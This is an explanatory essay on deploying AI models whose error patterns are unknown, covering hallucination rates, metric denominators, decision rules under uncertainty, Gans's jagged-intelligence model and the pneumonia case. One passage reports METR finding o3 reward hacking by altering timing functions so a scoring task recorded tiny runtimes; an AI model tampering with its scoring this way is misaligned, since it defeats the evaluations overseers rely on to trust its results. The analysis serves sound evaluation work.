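# Deploying AI models whose failures are unexplained

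## What an error rate does and does not tell a deployer

Developers test AI models before release and publish many of the results as rates, such as the share of questions a model answered wrongly. A deployer is the person or organisation that then puts the model to use and answers for the result, such as a hospital that uses a model to draft discharge letters or a bank that uses one to read loan files. Deployers often know roughly how often a model errs, but not where its errors occur or what causes them. An error rate leaves out both, and people disagree about whether deployers should go ahead without that information, and on what terms.

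An error rate is the share of cases a model gets wrong, on a stated set of cases and under a stated definition of wrong. An error pattern is which kinds of input or situation produce more errors. A systematic failure is an error the model makes repeatedly on the same kind of case. The cause is the reason a pattern exists, and it may lie in the model, its data or its surroundings. A failure is unexplained when people know its rate but are missing its pattern, its cause or both.

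### The o3 and o4-mini system card

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two models that work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer. It also published a system card, a report on its tests of the models. In one test, PersonQA, which asks for publicly available facts about people, OpenAI (2025) measured how often the models hallucinate, or make plausible but false statements. The hallucination rate was 0.33 for o3 and 0.48 for o4-mini, compared with 0.16 for the older o1.

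OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do badly, since smaller models have less knowledge of the world. The result for o3 was odder. On PersonQA, it got more questions right than o1 (0.59 against 0.47) but also hallucinated twice as often. The gap in hallucination was smaller on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, at 0.51 for o3 and 0.44 for o1. OpenAI observed that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes more true claims and more false ones, but wrote that finding the cause would take more research.

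A deployer about to replace o1 with o3 in a tool that answers questions about people therefore had good reason to expect more false statements and to plan for more checking. The deployer also could no longer safely assume that the newer model would be more reliable in every respect.

Beyond that, the card gave very little information. The false claims might have been mostly about obscure people, mostly about dates, or spread evenly over everything. Asked the same question twice, o3 might have repeated its false claim or produced a different one. In reporting the result, OpenAI also did not state whether the models could search the web during the test, which matters a lot to a company whose product does search. A recruiter checking candidates and a newspaper checking obituaries have quite different questions about people, but the card gave both the same error rate, 0.33.

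### What OpenAI later said about causes

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (September 2025) traces language models' false statements to two stages of their development. In the first stage, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and nothing in that text marks statements as true or false. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows consistent patterns. But a person's birthday follows no pattern, so the model has no way to work it out if the text seldom mentions it.

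*Why language models hallucinate*, the paper by Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues behind the post of the same name, states this as an inequality. The rate at which a language model generates errors is at least roughly twice the rate at which it makes mistakes when used to sort valid statements from invalid ones, in a mixture that is half valid statements and half random errors. Sorting mistakes can come from a poor model, or from facts so arbitrary that no pattern in the data separates true from false. A better model helps only with the first cause.

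The other stage is scoring. Most tests grade a model on accuracy alone, so a guess might earn a point but a blank never does. A model that guesses strangers' birthdays will be right about one time in 365, so over thousands of questions it will probably outscore a model that admits it doesn't know. OpenAI showed this effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the other 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

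This explains why language models hallucinate at all, but not why o3 did so twice as often as o1 on PersonQA, a result OpenAI's post does not mention. Presumably o1 also learned from next-word prediction and faced the same accuracy-based tests, so these factors alone cannot explain the difference. The account does fit the observation that o3 makes more claims, but this evidence does not show why o3 was readier to answer than o1. The question now has little practical urgency for OpenAI's customers, because a notice at the top of OpenAI's web copy of the card marks the system as no longer in production.

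### Pattern, cause and warning

The PersonQA result did not give deployers a pattern in the errors, a cause, or a warning at the moment of use that a particular answer is wrong. A deployer can have any one of these without the other two, though people tend to lump them together as "understanding" a model's failures.

The same system card reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the capabilities of advanced AI systems, caught o3 "reward hacking" in roughly 1% of all attempts. Reward hacking means pursuing a high score by illegitimate means instead of doing the task. On one task, which was to speed up a particular graphics-chip operation, METR found that o3 had successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. In some of those runs, o3 had changed the timing functions so that they recorded a tiny runtime. The 5-in-24 rate is reason to distrust o3's scores on that task, but it doesn't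 explain why tampering was so much more common there than average, or predict which future runs will involve it.

A failure can have a known cause but no pattern. Suppose an office scanner drops one page in fifty, at random, before the documents reach a model that summarises them. Engineers trace the faulty summaries to a worn feeder, which fully explains them. But no kind of document is affected more than any other, and the summary of a document with a missing page may read as smoothly as the rest. OpenAI's account of hallucination is a milder case. It gives a rough pattern, which is that models are more prone to errors on rare and arbitrary facts, but a deployer cannot see how often a given fact appeared in the training text and so cannot sort questions that way.

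OpenAI's post also happens to contain a warning that needs no theory. When its researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, the chatbot confidently produced three different titles, all wrong. It did the same with Kalai's birthday. A user who saw all three answers would know not to rely on any of them, without any idea why the chatbot fails on this question or which other people it fails on. (The trick depends on the answers differing. A model that gives the same wrong title every time sets off no alarm.)

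Models can also give the warning themselves by abstaining, which means declining to answer a case or passing it to someone else. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that o1-mini and o1-preview, which spend more time reasoning, left more questions unattempted than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o. It suggested that the o1 models may use the extra reasoning to recognise what they do not know.

The other common form of warning is a confidence score attached to each answer. Its calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the actual success rate, so answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is the score's ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. A model that gets 80% of its questions right and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its scores give no warning of which answers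 are more likely to be wrong.

The three kinds of knowledge support different actions. A deployer who knows which kinds of case the model tends to fail on can keep those cases away from it. A developer who knows the cause of the failures can attempt a repair or predict where else the same fault will appear. A warning lets a person step in on an individual case, even if nobody ever learns what went wrong.

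### How much an average can hide

An error rate is an average over all the cases in a test, and simple arithmetic limits what it can reveal about any part of them. Call a subset of cases that share some feature a slice: questions in Portuguese, for example, or X-rays from one make of machine. Suppose the model errs on a share *e* of all *N* cases, and the slice makes up a share *a* of them. There are *eN* errors in total, and at worst every one of them falls inside the slice, which contains *aN* cases. The error rate on the slice can therefore be as high as

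min(1, *e*/*a*),

where the 1 is there because a model cannot get more than all of the cases wrong.

If a model's overall error rate is 2%, its error rate could be as high as 100% on a group that makes up 2% of cases, 40% on a group that makes up 5%, and 4% on a group that makes up half. A low overall rate therefore gives assurance about large groups, but less about smaller ones. A high overall rate gives hardly any. If o3's error rate of 0.33 on PersonQA is a share of all questions, o3 could have got every question wrong about a group of people that makes up a third of the test.

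METR's figures show that such concentration happens in practice. Five runs in 24 is 21%, against an average of about 1%. The sample is small, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 42%, but even 7% is several times the average.

Compare two models that an insurer might use to sort 10,000 claims letters. Each makes 200 mistakes, so both have an error rate of 2%. Model A scatters its mistakes at random. Model B makes all of its mistakes on letters about policies that changed hands in the middle of the year, of which there are 500, and it gets 40% of those wrong. The published rate cannot separate the two models, yet they call for different handling:

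- If the insurer knows about B's slice, it can send those 500 letters to staff and let the model sort the other 9,500 without error. No such division by kind of letter helps with A.
- If the insurer does not know, B is the worse model for some of its customers. A broker who sends in ten letters, all about transferred policies, has less than a 1% chance of getting all ten sorted correctly (0.6 multiplied by itself ten times). With A, the chance is about 82%.
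- If transferred policies grow from 5% of the letters to 20%, B's overall error rate rises from 2% to 8%, although nobody has touched the model. A's stays at 2%.

The growth in transferred policies is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model is tested on and the cases it handles in use. Distribution shift can change any error rate, but it can do so far more when errors are concentrated in particular kinds of cases. A deployer cannot tell from the rate alone whether they are.

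### Wrong answers out of what?

So far the arithmetic has taken the error rate itself at face value. Published rates differ in their denominators, though, and the effect can be large. PersonQA is a case in point. OpenAI described the test as measuring accuracy on attempted answers and the hallucination rate as "how often the model hallucinated", which leaves it unclear whether 0.33 is a share of all the questions or only of those that o3 tried to answer. Both readings fit the published numbers, if accuracy is a share of all questions. They imply different counts:

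| False answers per 100 PersonQA questions | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If the rate is a share of all questions | 16 | 33 | 48 |
| If the rate is a share of attempted questions | 9 | 29 | 33 |

On the first reading, o3 produced about twice as many false answers as o1 and declined 8 in 100 questions, compared with o1's 37. On the second, it produced more than three times as many false answers and declined 12 in 100, compared with o1's 44.

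A third widely used denominator leaves out correct answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, reports a "hallucination rate" from its test of factual knowledge, which *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. According to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, the rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were wrong, partly right or not attempted. It measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it does not know the answer, which is worth measuring but differs from the share of answers that are false.

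Applied to the PersonQA figures, on the first reading above, this formula gives o3 a rate of 80% (33 of the 41 questions it did not get right) and o4-mini a rate of 75%, so o3 scores worse even though it gave fewer false answers.

In autumn 2026 the spread on this measure was very wide. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% on its highest effort setting. Google's Gemini 4 Argon stood at 4%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). To turn such a figure into errors per question asked, multiply it by the share of questions the model did not get right:

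wrong answers per question = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy).

Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 4% of the rest, or about 2 in every 100 questions overall. The company published no accuracy figure with GPT-6.2 Astra's rate, saying only that its accuracy was second to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Astra's accuracy was therefore between the 58% of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the 79% of Fable 5.2. At a rate of 59%, it gave somewhere between 12 and 25 wrong answers per 100 questions, which is many more than Argon's two but far fewer than 59.

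The same conversion works for other models. The September figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which used an earlier version of the test.

| Model | Test version | Correct | "Hallucination rate" | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 63% | 51% | 19 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September | 50% | 15% | 7.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | v1.1 | 48% | 4% | 2 |
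| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 58% | 11% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | about 57% | 12 |

(The last row works backwards from the test's net score, which is correct answers minus wrong ones. Fable 5.2 scored 67, so it gave about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, out of 21 that it did not get right.)

When Fable 5.2 does not answer a question correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time rather than no answer. It still errs on only about one question in eight, because it answers most of the test correctly. Carbon makes fewer than half as many errors but also gives 21 fewer correct answers per 100 questions. Which model suits a deployer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer, and the "hallucination rate" alone is a poor guide to that. A lower rate does not always mean fewer correct answers. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that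 the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy.

Argon appears twice in the table, and its rate fell from 15% to 4% in a month, most likely because the questions changed. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones, and revised others that were ambiguous or mistaken. GPT-6 Astra's rate only went from 51% to 50% after the same change. So a new set of questions on the same general subject, such as a deployer's own, can cut one model's rate by almost three quarters and leave another's almost unchanged.

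A model may also be deployed under different conditions from those it was tested under. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' description of its methods, the current test asks each model 3,000 questions, once each and without tools. A legal research product that looks up statutes before answering could have a much lower error rate than the tested model, or could make different errors, such as misreading a statute it has correctly found. The company also publishes results for fields such as law and health and for individual programming languages. But it scales each field's scores against those of the other models, so a law firm can see which model does best on legal questions but not how often that model gets them wrong.

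## The decision problem when errors cannot be located

Suppose a hospital knows exactly how many of its cases a model will get wrong. It still has to decide whether to use the model without knowing which cases those will be.

In this invented example, a hospital uses a model to copy doctors' free-text prescriptions into the pharmacy's order form. The hospital handles 10,000 prescriptions a month. Of these, 500 are critical because they are for drugs such as insulin, where a wrong dose can do serious harm. The other 9,500 are routine. The model will get 200 prescriptions wrong each month. A correct copy saves 20 euros in staff time. An error costs 50 euros on a routine prescription and 20,000 euros on a critical one, counting treatment, compensation and the harm to the patient.

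Standard tests seldom reflect consequences as uneven as these. *The Benchmark Trap* points out that benchmarks usually treat all errors as roughly comparable, but operators need to know what happens when the system makes a mistake in their own setting.

If *k* of the 200 errors fall on critical prescriptions, the hospital's monthly result from full deployment is

196,000 − 50(200 − *k*) − 20,000*k* = 186,000 − 19,950*k*,

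where 196,000 is the value of the 9,800 correct copies.

| Where the 200 errors fall | Critical errors | Monthly result (euros) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All on routine prescriptions | 0 | +186,000 |
| In proportion | 10 | −13,500 |
| All on critical prescriptions | 200 | −3,804,000 |

The error rate is 2% in every row. The hospital's alternative is to keep copying prescriptions by hand, which is assigned a value of zero. Against that baseline, the hospital makes money with nine critical errors a month and loses money with ten.

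### Four rules for choosing

The usual approach is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible result multiplied by its probability. Here each critical error lowers the result by the same amount, so the hospital only needs to estimate how many critical errors to expect per month, and it should deploy if that number is below 9.3. If the hospital thinks the errors are either all routine or all critical, it should deploy only if it is more than 95.3% sure that they are all routine.

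But the hospital may have no basis for any such probability. One old answer, the Laplace rule, is to give every possible state of affairs the same probability, but the result then depends on how the hospital divides up the possibilities. With equal probability on the three rows of the table, full deployment has an expected loss of 1,210,500. With equal probability on every number of critical errors from 0 to 200, the expected loss is 1,809,000. With equal probability on every possible placement of the 200 errors among the prescriptions, it is only 13,500. The hospital would refuse full deployment in all three cases, but this agreement depends on the assumed cost of a critical error. If that cost were 15,000 instead of 20,000, the third calculation would give an expected gain of 36,500, while the other two would still give large losses.

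Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald applied to decisions of this kind, needs no probabilities. The decision-maker takes the option whose worst result is best. The worst result of full deployment is a loss of 3,804,000 and the worst result of refusing is zero, so the hospital refuses. But maximin counts a far-fetched possibility as much as a likely one. The philosopher Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, imagines finding a plastic bag in a park. A companion who knows no more about the bag offers a bet: you pay a penny if it holds a red tetrahedron with certain initials in green ink, and otherwise you receive a million pounds. Under maximin you should decline. A hospital that followed maximin would accept a model with up to nine errors in 10,000 and reject one with ten, however good its evidence that the errors were all routine.

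Leonid Hurwicz, a Polish-American economist, proposed a compromise in 1951. The decision-maker picks a weight α between 0 and 1 for the best result, gives the remaining weight to the worst, and compares the totals:

α × best result + (1 − α) × worst result.

An α of 0 gives maximin, and an α of 1 is pure optimism. The hospital would deploy only if α were above 0.953, but it has no evidence from which to determine α. The rule also ignores every result between the best and the worst. Two models with the same best and worst results would get the same score even if one were at its best in 199 of 200 scenarios and the other at its worst in 199 of 200. Gaspars-Wieloch observes that Hurwicz's criterion can lead to quite illogical results, and proposes combining it with Laplace's approach to include a range of relatively good and bad payoffs.

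The fourth rule is minimax regret, from the statistician Leonard Savage. An option's regret in a scenario is how much less it earns than the best option in that scenario. The decision-maker takes the option whose largest regret is smallest. The hospital's largest regret from deploying is 3,804,000, while its largest regret from refusing is the 186,000 it gives up when all the errors are routine, so under this rule it refuses.

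An option's regret depends on which other options are available, so adding an option can reverse the choice between the existing ones. Suppose the hospital is choosing between refusing and a trial on 4% of prescriptions, with the same 2% error rate. The trial earns 7,440 at best and loses 152,160 at worst, so its largest regret is 152,160. The largest regret from refusing is only 7,440, so the hospital refuses. If full deployment is also an option, the largest regret from refusing rises to 186,000, because full deployment might have earned that much. The largest regret from the trial rises to only 178,560. Adding full deployment therefore makes the hospital choose the trial, even though it still rejects full deployment. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compares rules of this kind by the axioms they satisfy. One axiom is that adding an irrelevant option should leave the choice unchanged,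 and the online notes *Decision rules when the agent is ignorant of all probabilities* record that minimax regret fails it.

### Why a better rule is hard to find

*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) presents a short argument, simplified from Hurwicz's own work, which suggests that a search for a fifth rule without these defects will fail.

An option can be described by its payoffs in three scenarios. If the decision-maker has no idea how likely each scenario is, it should not matter which payoff occurs in which scenario. It also should not matter whether two scenarios are treated as one, if each option being compared has the same payoff in both.

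1. Compare (0, 0, 1) with (1, 1, 0). Each has the same payoff in the first two scenarios, so those two can merge, which leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0). These are the same payoffs in a different order, so the options are equally good.
2. (1, 1, 0) is a reordering of (0, 1, 1), so those two are equally good as well.
3. Therefore (0, 0, 1) is exactly as good as (0, 1, 1).

An option with a payoff between 0 and 1 in the middle scenario lies between (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), so it must be as good as they are. So only the best and worst payoffs count, which was Hurwicz's result. But (0, 1, 1) is never worse than (0, 0, 1) and is better in one scenario, so surely a sensible person would prefer it.

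Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, finds the same conflict. As Schwarz presents the result, no decision rule can meet all five of these conditions. Preferences must be transitive. Adding an option must not change the ranking of two others. An option that is better in one scenario and no worse in the rest must be preferred. Swapping payoffs between two scenarios must not matter. Splitting a scenario in two must not matter either. Gustafsson would drop the condition on splitting and keep the Laplace rule, arguing that all plausible rules are sensitive to how one divides up the possibilities.

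Schwarz concludes instead that nobody ever needs such a rule, because people always have at least vague probabilities. He also doubts Gustafsson's version of the Laplace rule. Under that version, someone who has seen 1,000 ravens, all black, would apparently have to bet that the next one isn't black, since there are more ways to be another colour.

Schwarz's position is more useful for the hospital. The hospital only has to judge whether critical errors are likely to average more or fewer than 9.3 a month, which doesn't require an exact probability. It may know, for instance, that insulin prescriptions have more complicated dosing instructions than most, which is a reason to expect more than the proportional ten. Worst cases still matter separately from the average if a single bad month would close the hospital, or if it would be wrong to expose patients to that risk for the sake of savings.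 But a hospital that refuses to estimate at all can only use the four rules above, which have the defects already described.

### Separating the costly cases

Suppose the hospital has a third option, split deployment, in which the model copies the 9,500 routine prescriptions and staff continue to copy the 500 critical ones. If all 200 errors fall on routine prescriptions, split deployment earns 9,300 × 20 − 200 × 50 = 176,000 euros. It earns slightly more if some of the errors would have fallen on critical prescriptions, because those errors no longer happen.

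| Option | All errors routine | In proportion | All errors critical | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full deployment | 186,000 | −13,500 | −3,804,000 | 3,994,000 |
| No deployment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 190,000 |
| Split deployment | 176,000 | 176,700 | 190,000 | 10,000 |

Maximin, minimax regret, and Hurwicz's rule at any α all select split deployment. It also has the highest expected value unless the hospital expects fewer than one critical error every two months. The disagreement between the rules no longer matters, and the hospital resolved it without learning where the errors fall, using only what it already knew about which errors would do the most harm.

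Split deployment is also much less sensitive to the error rate. A routine error costs the hospital 70 euros, including 50 to correct it and the 20 the hospital would otherwise have gained. The model could therefore get more than a quarter of the routine prescriptions wrong before the hospital lost money.

Setting critical prescriptions aside depends on recognising them beforehand. A list of drug names catches insulin, but it misses an ordinary painkiller prescribed to a patient with failing kidneys. If the list misses *j* critical prescriptions and the model gets all of them wrong, the worst monthly result is 176,000 − 19,930*j*. That is positive for up to eight misses and negative for nine or more, so the list has to catch at least 492 of the 500. The model may well be bad at the prescriptions the list misses, because what makes a prescription hard to recognise as dangerous can also make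 it hard to copy. The problem is worse in some jobs. If the model's task were to find the dangerous prescriptions, the hospital could not set them aside before using it.

The guaranteed result has other limits. It would fall from 176,000 to 86,000 euros if half of all prescriptions were critical. If the hospital had to hire staff to copy the 500 prescriptions, the guarantee would disappear once copying cost 352 euros per prescription. The arithmetic also assumes that costs add up, but 200 small errors that all delay the same drug in the same week may do more harm than 200 scattered ones.

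*On Jaggedness* describes a related toy model, in which a piece of work consists of several tasks and its output is the product of how well each is done. If an AI does two tasks at 0.9 and 0.2 and a person does both at 0.6, the AI alone produces 0.18 and the person alone 0.36. The best mixture, with the AI doing the first task and the person the second, produces 0.54. When handing tasks back and forth is easy, the AI's weakness does little damage. But a manager has to know which task is the weak one to form that mixture. The hospital doesn't know this, but it can still sort by cost, which requires less information.

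### Gans's model of uneven reliability

A deployer that cannot sort tasks by cost needs to know how much it loses by not seeing where the AI is reliable. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, published by the economist Joshua Gans in January 2026, studies this loss mathematically. "Jagged" means that an AI does well on one task and badly on another that looks much the same.

Gans places all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. At scattered points on the line the AI has the right answer. Between two such points it interpolates, drawing a straight line from one known answer to the next. The true answers wander randomly in between (they follow Brownian motion, the mathematics of a particle jostled about in a fluid), so the AI's expected squared error grows with distance from the known points. In a gap of length *X*, at a distance *d* from one end, it is

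*d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*.

This is zero at both ends and reaches *X*/4 in the middle. Its average over the gap is *X*/6, so longer gaps have larger errors.

Users also spend more of their time in the long gaps. Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, for an average of 5. Somebody walking across spends 20% of the time on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. In general, the experienced average is the ordinary average multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. For the bridge, CV is 3/5, which gives 5 × 1.36 = 6.8 metres.

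Gans assumes that the known points fall at random on a line, with an average density of λ per unit length. The average gap between them is then 1/λ, but the average gap that a user lands in is 2/λ, and the average error a user meets is a sixth of that, or 1/(3λ). An evaluator who tested every gap equally often would measure an average error half as large.

Next comes the decision. Using the AI on a task pays 1 − error/*q*, and not using it pays 0. The number *q* is the largest error at which using the AI is still worthwhile, so it is high when mistakes are cheap and low when they are expensive. A "blind" user, who cannot tell good tasks from bad ones, gets an average of

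1 − 1/(3λ*q*) = 1 − 1/*R*, where *R* = 3λ*q*,

and should adopt the AI only if *R* ≥ 1. *R* is simply the tolerable error divided by the average error. The same arithmetic predicts a quarrel inside organisations. A manager who relies on a test that weights all gaps equally will see a ratio twice as high as the one staff experience, and may adopt a system that loses value on the tasks they actually have.

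### What it is worth to see the gaps

At *R* = 0.5 the average error is twice what the user can tolerate. A user who doesn't know the local error would average 1 − 2 = −1 per task, and so refuses to use the AI. A user who is shown the same AI's local error before each task hands over only the tasks where it is below *q*. This user hands over roughly 35% of tasks and averages about 0.18 per task over all tasks.

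Gans calls the sighted user "calibrated". In the terms used earlier, the user needs discrimination as well as calibration.

Gans's formula gives these payoffs per task:

| *R* | Blind, must use the AI | Blind, may refuse | Sighted | Gain from sight if free to refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The last column shows the most a user should pay per task for a perfect reading. It peaks at *R* = 1, where a user without a reading has no reason to prefer handing a task over to holding it back. A reading changes few decisions when *R* is far from 1, since few tasks are worth handing over at much lower values and few are worth holding back at much higher ones.

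Gans also gives a condition for when an organisation should make staff verify reliability before each use, but compares verification with blind use on every task. By that standard, verification at *R* = 0.5 is worth up to 1.18 per task, which is the right figure for workers whose employer has ordered them to use the AI. For a deployer who is free to refuse, the figure is 0.18. Gans's remark that human review is most valuable when a system is "almost" good enough holds only if the alternative to review includes refusing to use the AI. Compared with forced blind use, review keeps gaining value as the AI gets worse.

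### Better models and slow learning

In Gans's model, a better AI has more known points. Doubling their number halves the average error but leaves the errors just as uneven. In the bridge example, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer ones. Scaling also does nothing for a blind user until *R* reaches 1. If the AI improves from *R* = 0.5 to *R* = 1, the sighted user's gain nearly doubles while the blind user's stays at zero.

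The location of an improvement also matters. Suppose an engineer can add one support to a 10-metre stretch of the bridge that has an 8-metre gap and a 2-metre gap. Putting it in the middle of the longer gap cuts the experienced average, which weights each gap by its length, from 6.8 metres to 3.6, while putting it in the middle of the shorter gap cuts it only to 6.6. The ordinary average falls from 5 metres to 3.3 either way, so a developer judged on a test that weights gaps equally has no reason to prefer the first repair, even though it helps users sixteen times as much.

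Few users can reliably tell how error-prone an AI is on a particular task, so Gans asks how fast they could learn this by using the AI and checking its answers. In his model, the user assumes that similar tasks have similar reliability and always tests where uncertainty is greatest. Gans derives an upper bound on the uncertainty that remains about the least understood task. The bound depends heavily on how many separate ways tasks can vary. If reliability changes abruptly from task to task, halving the bound takes about 4 times as many tests when tasks vary in one way, and about 2,000 times as many when they vary in ten. This fits the common experience that people soon learn what an AI can do with a fixed template but never quite learn what it can do with open-ended requests. Gans calls this result a speed limit, but an upper bound on remaining uncertainty guarantees a minimum rate of learning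 and does not rule out faster learning.

The other obstacle is caution, because users who delegate only the tasks they believe are safe get no evidence about the rest. If the next version of the AI improves on tasks they have learned to avoid, and those tasks are too different from their usual ones to draw inferences from, they will never find out. Gans calls this the abstention trap. Users can escape it by deliberately testing the AI on less familiar tasks, and improvements are easiest to discover on tasks just beyond those they already trust it with.

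### How well the assumptions hold

Gans presents the line and the random walk as simplifications that make the algebra tractable, and the main idea doesn't depend on them. When tasks are spread over many dimensions, large empty regions still make up a larger share of the space than of the number of regions, though the exact factor of two no longer holds.

A more doubtful assumption is that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. Developers have most data on the things people often do, so popular tasks may sit where the known points are dense. If 80% of the traffic on the bridge kept to the short spans, the experienced average would be 3.2 metres, better than the plain average of 5. A retitled version of the paper, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), allows for this. According to its abstract, losses in deployment exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when the tasks an organisation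 uses most are those the system handles worst. Whether a benchmark overstates a system's performance therefore depends on the workplace.

Tests can also favour hard tasks. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, the industry's pre-release evaluations generally consist of prompts that testers pick for being difficult, severe or adversarial. A model would probably fail these more often than prompts from ordinary use.

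The abstention trap relies on the assumption that a new version is no worse than the old one on any task. Gans makes this assumption to isolate the effect of missing information, but deployers cannot count on it. OpenAI's o3, for example, made false statements about people at twice the rate of the older o1. Users who miss a new version's hidden improvements lose some value, but those who assume it is safe for the same tasks as the old version may run into new failures.

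The basic model uses one *q* for every task, so it doesn't distinguish critical from routine prescriptions. An extension penalizes large errors in proportion to their square. Two deployers can then reasonably disagree about which of two AIs is better. A deployer whose errors do little harm would choose the AI with the lower average error, while one whose errors do serious harm would choose the AI with fewer extreme errors, even if its average error is higher.

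### How much to pay for the pattern

The value of information is the expected result of choosing after learning something, minus the expected result of the best choice without it. It is zero if nothing the deployer might learn would change the decision.

Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 60% chance that all the errors are routine, a 30% chance that they fall in proportion and a 10% chance that they are all critical. If split deployment is impossible, full deployment has an expected loss of 272,850 euros a month, so the hospital does not deploy and earns nothing. If it could first learn which scenario was true, it would deploy only when all the errors were routine and earn 186,000 euros a month. The information is therefore worth 0.6 × 186,000 = 111,600 euros a month.

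If split deployment is possible, the hospital already expects 177,610 a month from it. Learning the scenario would help only if all the errors are routine, in which case the hospital would gain another 10,000 by letting the model take the critical prescriptions too. The information is therefore now worth 6,000 on average. Knowing exactly which 200 prescriptions will go wrong would be worth more, because the hospital could give only those to staff.

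| What the hospital learns | Monthly value without split deployment | Monthly value with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which of the three scenarios is true | 111,600 | 6,000 |
| Exactly which prescriptions will go wrong | 196,000 | 18,390 |

A deployer should first ask whether it can exclude the cases where an error would do serious harm, and only then decide how much effort to put into finding the pattern in the model's failures. If it cannot exclude them, finding that pattern is very valuable.

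Partial information can also be worth nearly as much as certainty. Suppose the hospital does not split deployment. A pharmacist checks the model's copies of 20 randomly chosen critical prescriptions, and the hospital deploys the model only if all 20 are right. If every error is critical, the model gets 40% of critical prescriptions wrong, and the chance that all 20 are right is about 1 in 27,000. The check is worth about 108,900 a month, compared with 111,600 for certainty.

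That figure depends on which scenarios the hospital listed. Suppose the model actually makes 25 critical errors a month, or 5% of critical prescriptions, and the hospital left that scenario out. The model would have a 36% chance of passing the check, and if it passed, the hospital would deploy it and lose 312,750 a month. A hospital that takes this possibility seriously should pay for a larger check.

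These amounts recur for as long as the pattern lasts. If the hospital expects to replace the model after six months, learning which scenario holds is worth at most 669,600 euros without split deployment and 36,000 euros with it. The hospital would then have to find out which scenario holds for the new model.

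## The view that failures must be understood before deployment

Some researchers hold that for decisions that can kill or imprison people, understanding a model's failures should be a condition of using it. A hospital that weighs the value of finding a model's error pattern against the cost of finding it treats that understanding as optional. The researchers value explanations because they guide repairs, help predict new failures, and can expose errors that testing misses because the dangerous answer scores best on the test data.

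The underlying worry is also common in the industry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that developers do not understand how their own AI systems work, and calls this "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Anthropic still sells those systems. The best-known team to act on the stricter view worked on pneumonia in the 1990s and left its most accurate model unused.

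### The pneumonia models

Roughly one in ten of the pneumonia patients in the project's data died. The aim was to predict each patient's risk so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and, for them, safer.

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients from a database of 78 American hospitals and tested them on 4,352 more. They used each model to identify the patients with the lowest predicted risk of death, then counted how many of those had died. When each model was used to select about 30% of patients, fewer than 1.5% of those selected had died. A neural network was among the best, but all eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

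The network had a clearer lead on a second set of 2,287 patients. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) predicted death, severe complications and emergency admission to intensive care. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the bad outcome than to one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The best neural network scored 0.863, compared with 0.774 for logistic regression, a standard method in medicine that adds up a weight for each of the patient's features.

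The team nevertheless chose logistic regression for use on patients, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues recounted in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Rich Caruana had worked on the project. The team had also tried a rule learner, which produces if-then statements that people can read. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying.

The rule was true of the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and people with asthma often seek care sooner, according to slides by Caruana (2017). The treatment worked so well that these patients died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

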